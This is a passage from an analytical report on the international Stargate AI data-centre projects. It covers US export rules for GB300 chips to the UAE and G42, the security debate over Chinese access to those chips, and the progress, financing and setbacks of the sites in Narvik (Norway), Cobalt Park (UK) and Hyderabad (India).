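| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | No | No date set |
| MGX | Yes, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | – |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Yes, unless BIS adds them to the list | – |

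The exemption applies only if the company that finally receives the chips and every end user are on the list (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, 2026). G42, Oracle and OpenAI all qualify. Khazna, which is building the site, was not listed under its own name in late August (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740*, 2026). Its absence matters only if Khazna takes delivery of the chips or counts as an end user.

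The rule sets no limit on the number of chips. The main constraint is now the expiry date of G42's approval. The full gigawatt is not due until 2028, so most of the chips for the last 800 MW, about 348,000, would probably ship after April 2027. Unless G42 has become a US company or won a new approval by then, any further chips it receives will need a licence. Oracle and OpenAI could still import chips without a licence, but perhaps not for a cluster in which G42 is the recipient or an end user.

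In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States. The executives had made no final decision, and G42 declined to comment, according to TNW.

### What the UAE gave in return

The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres in return for the chips, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

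G42 had already cut many of its ties with China before the 2025 deal. Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic growth, told Congress in February 2026 that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had severed its ties. His assurance covers only G42, not the UAE as a whole. Just Security found no visible new concession on China when the US loosened the rules in July.

The investment is even harder to check. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) reports only that the UAE "reaffirmed" a commitment to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure. If matching means dollar for dollar, Stargate UAE alone would require $30 billion to $38 billion. The UAE's trade minister said in July that the country was ahead of schedule on a much wider pledge of $1.4 trillion, but that total does not show how much has gone into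 American data centres. MGX committed some Emirati money to them from the start.

### The security dispute

Critics mainly worry that China will get to use the chips, and that the United States has given up a means of influence and will come to depend on the Gulf for computing power.

China could benefit from the chips even if they all stay in Abu Dhabi, because a Chinese company could rent computing time on them remotely. A Just Security article co-written by Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Sam Winter-Levy, who also co-wrote the Carnegie study, warns that the limits on such access were conditions of the export licences. Approved companies no longer need licences, so those limits no longer apply to them.

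Exporters still need a licence to ship chips to a company headquartered in China, or when they know the chips will train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, according to Covington. But neither restriction seems to cover a Chinese firm that rents computing time for an ordinary commercial model.

G42 says it controls access itself. According to Semafor, it screens customers, bars Chinese nationals from working in its data centres, and monitors its machines for signs that a customer is training a very large model. Helberg told Congress that G42 had also agreed to build a system through which American officials could check who was using its clusters. Such a system would be a stronger safeguard than a promise, but the July rule does not require it. CEPA also doubts that BIS has the staff and money to enforce security terms.

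Chinese firms also had a more direct route to chips through their subsidiaries abroad. FDD (2026), a policy brief from a Washington think tank, argues that the end of the diffusion rule left it unclear whether American companies needed a licence to sell to these subsidiaries. Orders from Southeast Asia surged over the following year. On 31 May 2026, BIS said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that they do, wherever the subsidiary is. The United States had already relaxed its policy on sales to China itself in January, when it began to consider applications for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case instead of presuming denial (Mayer Brown, 2026). The H200 is older and less powerful than the GB300.

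The worry about dependence predates the framework. *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) compared this dependence to America's former reliance on Gulf oil. Defenders reply that American companies will run much of the capacity. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* notes that American customers will use and sell the computing power from Stargate UAE. This gives those customers some control over who uses it, but does not protect them if the host government changes its policy or a missile hits the data centre.

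Just Security argues that Washington gave away control over computing power and got little for it. The criticism applies more to the Emirati government, whose approval has no end date, than to G42. G42 is considering a sale to American owners because of the April 2027 deadline, so Washington still has considerable influence over the company.

Mohammed Soliman defends the sales in the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) as part of a wider "compute diplomacy" that sets a precedent for AI deals with other partners. A related argument is that the Gulf will buy Chinese technology if it cannot buy American. According to ECFR, Chinese suppliers moved in after the 2023 restrictions, which gives this argument some support. But the alternatives G42 developed while it waited for licences in 2025 were all with American companies (AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm).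 *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's CSET, takes a middle position and calls for formal oversight of the Gulf deals within a wider international framework.

The Trump family's business interests have made the argument more bitter. Four days before the president's inauguration, Emirati-linked investors put half a billion dollars into World Liberty Financial, the family's cryptocurrency company, according to a report by Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee. Sheikh Tahnoon, who controls G42, backed the investment. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about the July rule. Helberg denied that the rule was a favour, arguing that the United States wants to export AI chips anyway. No investigation has found improper conduct, according to TNW, but the next Congress could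 reopen the question just as G42's approval runs out.

### Norway, the UK and India

Norway, the UK and India are not in the country groups for which BIS enforces the chip licence requirement, so Nvidia can ship GB300s there without a licence unless the recipient or its parent is headquartered in China or another country under an arms embargo.

| Country | Licence for GB300 chips | Position under the 2025 diffusion rule | GPUs at the project's stated maximum |
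|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Yes, except for approved recipients | Limited quantity | 435,000 |
| Norway | No | Close ally | 226,000 |
| UK | No | Close ally | 31,000 |
| India | No | Limited quantity | 435,000 |

The US Commerce Department drafted a rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to any country, but withdrew it on 13 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Countries that wanted more than 200,000 chips might have had to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees, according to 3DTested's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change*. The Indian project at its full gigawatt would have been well over that threshold, the Norwegian project at its maximum size slightly over it, and the British project far below it. As things stand, chip licences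 cannot explain why OpenAI paused the British project or why Microsoft took OpenAI's place in Norway.

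## Norway, the UK and India: what was signed, dropped and built

OpenAI never signed a lease for the Norwegian site, and nothing published suggests that it signed one in Britain. It has an agreement with the Tata group in India, but no data centre has been built under it yet.

### Norway

Nscale and Aker had committed money to only the first 20 MW of the 230 MW planned at Kvandal, just outside Narvik. Nscale said the rest depended on signing customers. A further 290 MW were only "ambitions".

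Electricity is cheap there because the region has plenty of hydropower, few people or factories to use it, and too few power lines to send the surplus elsewhere. A data centre can use the surplus locally. In May 2026 Nscale signed a power contract for the first phase with Vattenfall, the Swedish state-owned utility, as Baxtel's *Data Center News* reported. The companies did not disclose the contract's size.

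| Date | Step at Narvik | Firm commitment? |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI "welcomes the opportunity" to be a first customer | No |
| July 2025 | Nscale and Aker put about $1 billion into the first 20 MW | Yes |
| By October 2025 | Microsoft rents about 52,000 GB300 chips | Yes |
| April 2026 | Microsoft rents more than 30,000 Rubin chips, for delivery in 2027 | Yes |
| May 2026 | Five lenders provide $790 million for 108 MW | Yes |
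| May 2026 | The loan can grow by another $790 million, for 115 MW more | No |
| By September 2026 | The contractor Hent signs for three buildings, 100 MW in total | Yes |

Microsoft had contracted for about half of the planned GPUs well before OpenAI's share became available. Nscale (2025) mentioned the contract for 52,000 chips in October 2025, and Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) valued Microsoft's earlier commitment to the site at $6.2 billion. At 2.3 kW each, those chips need about 120 MW of the planned 230 MW, which left at most 110 MW for OpenAI. On 14 April, Nscale (2026) announced a second Microsoft contract, for Rubin chips. These are the generation after Blackwell, so the figure of 2.3 kW per chip does not apply, but the two contracts together may use most of the 230 MW.

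Reports conflict on whether OpenAI still has any use of the site. Bloomberg Law reported that OpenAI held talks with Nscale but never reached an agreement. ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying the company was "moving ahead with our plans in Norway" and would work with Microsoft to get computing power there. In September, *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (Fenstad, 2026) still described OpenAI as the customer.

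Most likely, Microsoft is Nscale's tenant and OpenAI is, or will be, Microsoft's customer. Neither company has said how many chips that involves or whether they will be the ones at Narvik. The contract with Microsoft is the one that matters to Nscale and its lenders.

One of those lenders is Export Finance Norway, the state's export credit agency, so the project has some public money behind it. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on Nscale’s US$790 Million Norway Data Center Financing* (2026) describes the loan as a $725 million term facility and a $65 million revolving one, but does not give the agency's share. The loan comes to about $7.3 million per megawatt, which would pay for much of the buildings but not the chips. Nscale (2026) acknowledged that the second $790 million is uncommitted, so the lenders can still refuse it.

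Hent's three buildings are under construction and due for completion in 2027, according to Fenstad. That is 17 to 29 months after the announcement, so Narvik will entirely miss the target of 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026. The 100 MW is also less than Microsoft's first contract requires, so Nscale will have to order more buildings unless it has already done so without announcing them.

Cooling and waste-heat requirements could slow the work. In June 2026, politicians in Narvik agreed to a study of a plant that would cool the data centre with seawater. Digi.no's *Ja til sjøvannskjøling av datasenter i Bjerkvik* reported that the plant must be in place before production starts in 2027, and that Nscale must first document how the warm water returned to the sea would affect marine life. In September, the energy regulator, NVE, threatened to fine Nscale for starting construction without a required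 study of how to use the waste heat. NVE set a deadline of 15 November, according to NTB's *NVE gir Nscale varsel om tvangsmulkt* (2026). It is unclear whether Nscale met the deadline.

Nscale's other site in the region, at Glomfjord, is four months behind schedule. *Spår børskrasj for KI-sentre som bygges på gigantgjeld* (Osgjerd and Strøm, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that attributes the delay to repeated leaks, technical problems and a fire.

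### Norway's grid queue and Nscale's American project

Kvandal has a grid allocation of 230 MW, which can grow to 290 MW, according to NTB. That is enough for the first phase but well below the 520 MW in the original plan.

Nscale has also asked Statnett, the national grid operator, for 140 MW at Ballangsleira, elsewhere in the municipality of Narvik, and for up to 1 GW at Hemnes in Helgeland, further south. Although the region has a surplus of hydropower, Valle (2026) reported in *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland* that the queue is so full that other applicants would have to drop out before Nscale could get capacity at Hemnes.

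Nscale, a London company whose largest shareholder is Norwegian, is building its biggest project, Monarch, in West Virginia. *Nscale bygger gigantdatasenter i USA med eget gasskraftverk for 640 mrd* (Sævold, 2026) reports that the campus will have its own gas-fired power plant and is due to start operating at the end of 2027. The cost in the title is 640 billion Norwegian kroner, or about $69 billion. SiliconANGLE reported that the 2,250-acre site could in theory hold more than 8 GW. The much smaller buildings at Narvik are due to start operating at about the same time as Monarch.

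Monarch's date is no more certain than Narvik's, though. Anthropic has agreed to contracts worth up to $44.6 billion with Nscale, but Nscale had no committed financing for that build when it filed for a New York share listing in September. The filing, as reported in *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026), is the source of these details and also shows revenue of just $140.6 million for the first half of the year. Nscale therefore can't easily build data halls before it has tenants for them.

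In November 2026 it emerged that Microsoft had declined an option with Nscale worth tens of billions of dollars. The option was for a site in Texas, not Narvik, according to Reuters' *Microsoft rejects multibillion-dollar AI deal with UK’s Nscale, FT reports* (2026). It would have more than doubled the capacity Microsoft rents there. Microsoft made the decision months earlier and kept its existing Texas contract, according to an anonymous source in *Microsoft gives up potential Nscale expansion order* (2026), from the Chinese financial site JRJ. On the day the news broke, Nscale corrected its October 2025 announcement of the Texas deal. It removed a sentence, which it now called incorrect, about a Microsoft option on a second phase of 700 MW.

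### The United Kingdom

Stargate UK was small by comparison, at about 18 MW for the first 8,000 GPUs and 71 MW for the full 31,000. The only site OpenAI named, Cobalt Park, has about 35 MW of data centre capacity today. OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with the British government and explicitly labelled its commitments non-binding, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*.

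OpenAI announced the pause on 9 April 2026, just after the quarter in which it was supposed to take up the first chips. It promised to go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) also linked the decision to OpenAI cutting back its spending plans before a stock market listing.

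The complaint about energy is fair. At three times the American price, British industrial power would cost roughly 25 cents per kilowatt-hour. In Epoch AI's cost model, the difference adds about $1.2 million a year per megawatt of computing equipment, or about $84 million a year for the full 71 MW. That is 14 percent on top of the total of roughly $600 million for a similar site in the United States, which is a good reason to build elsewhere. But British power was already expensive when OpenAI announced the project in September 2025.

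Regulation is a weaker explanation. OpenAI's main complaint about it was copyright. The government had planned to exempt AI training from copyright, but after protests from musicians and other artists it adopted an interim position in March that barred open access to copyrighted works. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, called OpenAI's argument "laughable" because other European countries have similar rules. The copyright dispute is also about training models, whereas OpenAI had presented Stargate UK as a place to run its existing models for public services, finance and other users that need their data handled in Britain.

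High energy prices can explain why OpenAI paused Stargate UK, but not why it signed no lease in Norway, where power is cheap. The Norwegian news came less than a week after the British pause. In March, OpenAI had reorganised its Stargate team and decided to rent more servers from large cloud companies instead of building its own data centres, according to Data Centre Review's *OpenAI puts Stargate UK on pause, cites ‘high energy costs’*. That policy fits what happened in both countries. High prices probably made Stargate UK an easy project to cut, but the wish to spend less looks like the main reason.

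OpenAI also had little work to pause. Computer Weekly found that in April Cobalt Park had no planning applications for new data centre capacity and no construction under way. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer for the British government, told the magazine that the pause looked calculated and that OpenAI might also be using it to press ministers for clearer support.

The government's main offer to the site was a place in an AI Growth Zone, which promised a shorter wait for a grid connection. That would have helped Nscale build sooner, but it would not have committed OpenAI to renting anything.

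Nscale's data centre project at Loughton, north-east of London, was never part of Stargate UK, but it had a far more committed tenant and lost it because of a delay to the grid connection. Microsoft had agreed to rent the 50 MW data centre from early 2027. On 19 October 2026 it confirmed that it had pulled out, according to AFP's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026). The delay had pushed the expected date for power into the 2030s, JRJ reported.

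OpenAI had not announced a restart of Stargate UK by early December 2026. ITPro relayed a Bloomberg report that Google would rent the capacity OpenAI had given up, but described the site as a London facility, so the report may not concern Cobalt Park. OpenAI kept talking to the government about supplying ChatGPT to public services, which does not require a data centre in Britain.

### India

In 2025 the press reported that OpenAI was looking to build a data centre of about 1 GW in India. Its February 2026 agreement with Tata started at 100 MW, enough for about 43,000 GPUs. The other 900 MW is a possibility, like the 31,000 GPUs in Britain.

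The builder is HyperVault, the data centre subsidiary of Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the group's IT company. On 5 September 2026 HyperVault announced that it had secured 264 acres in Hyderabad, in the southern state of Telangana, for a campus of up to 1 GW. HyperVault and its partners expect to invest up to 700 billion rupees ($7.4 billion), according to Reuters' *India's TCS unit to invest up to $7.4 billion* (2026).

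The announcement did not name OpenAI as a tenant, although the campus's size matches OpenAI's upper figure and HyperVault says it is building for "frontier AI companies and hyperscalers". HyperVault could put the first 100 MW somewhere else. TCS told the stock exchange that it would build the campus in phases, in line with customer demand (The Pioneer, *TCS’s HyperVault to build Rs 70,000 Cr AI data centre in Hyderabad*, 2026). The full gigawatt therefore depends on tenants who have yet to sign, as the later phases at Narvik did.

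TCS and the American investment firm TPG have committed up to 180 billion rupees (about $1.9 billion) to HyperVault, with TPG's share capped at 88.2 billion rupees, according to Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Hub Powers 1GW Campus in Hyderabad*. The commitment was to HyperVault as a whole and came before it announced the campus. Even if all the money went to Hyderabad, it would cover only about a quarter of the planned investment.

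The $7.4 billion can't include many chips. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of capacity in Abu Dhabi costs $37.9 billion with chips, so customers or other investors would probably have to provide about another $30 billion for Hyderabad. G42 seems to be paying that cost in the UAE, but nobody has said who would pay it in India.

The idea for the project came out of a meeting in Davos in January 2026 between Telangana's chief minister, Revanth Reddy, and the chairman of Tata's holding company. A state minister said that Telangana had beaten five other states to win the project, according to The Pioneer's *Tata group to build 1GW AI data centre campus in Hyderabad* (2026). The state's agreement with the companies is a memorandum of understanding, according to Times of Oman's *TCS-HyperVault signs MoU with Telangana* (2026). Neither side has published what Telangana offered in land, tax or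 cheaper power. The clearest incentive is India's national tax holiday, which would benefit a foreign tenant such as OpenAI more directly than HyperVault.

HyperVault has given even less detail about the power supply. It says the campus will use green energy but has not named a supplier, a power plant or a date for a grid connection. Nscale had a grid allocation and a power contract for the Narvik site, which is less than a quarter as large.

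By December 2026 HyperVault had the land but had not announced the start of construction. Hart gives the target opening date as 2 June 2028, 21 months after the land announcement. That is the anniversary of Telangana's founding, so the date may have been chosen as much for political reasons as for engineering ones. The Carnegie study's estimate for a grid-connected site in India is 39 months, which would put the opening in December 2029. HyperVault could still open a first building by June 2028 and add most of the gigawatt of capacity later.
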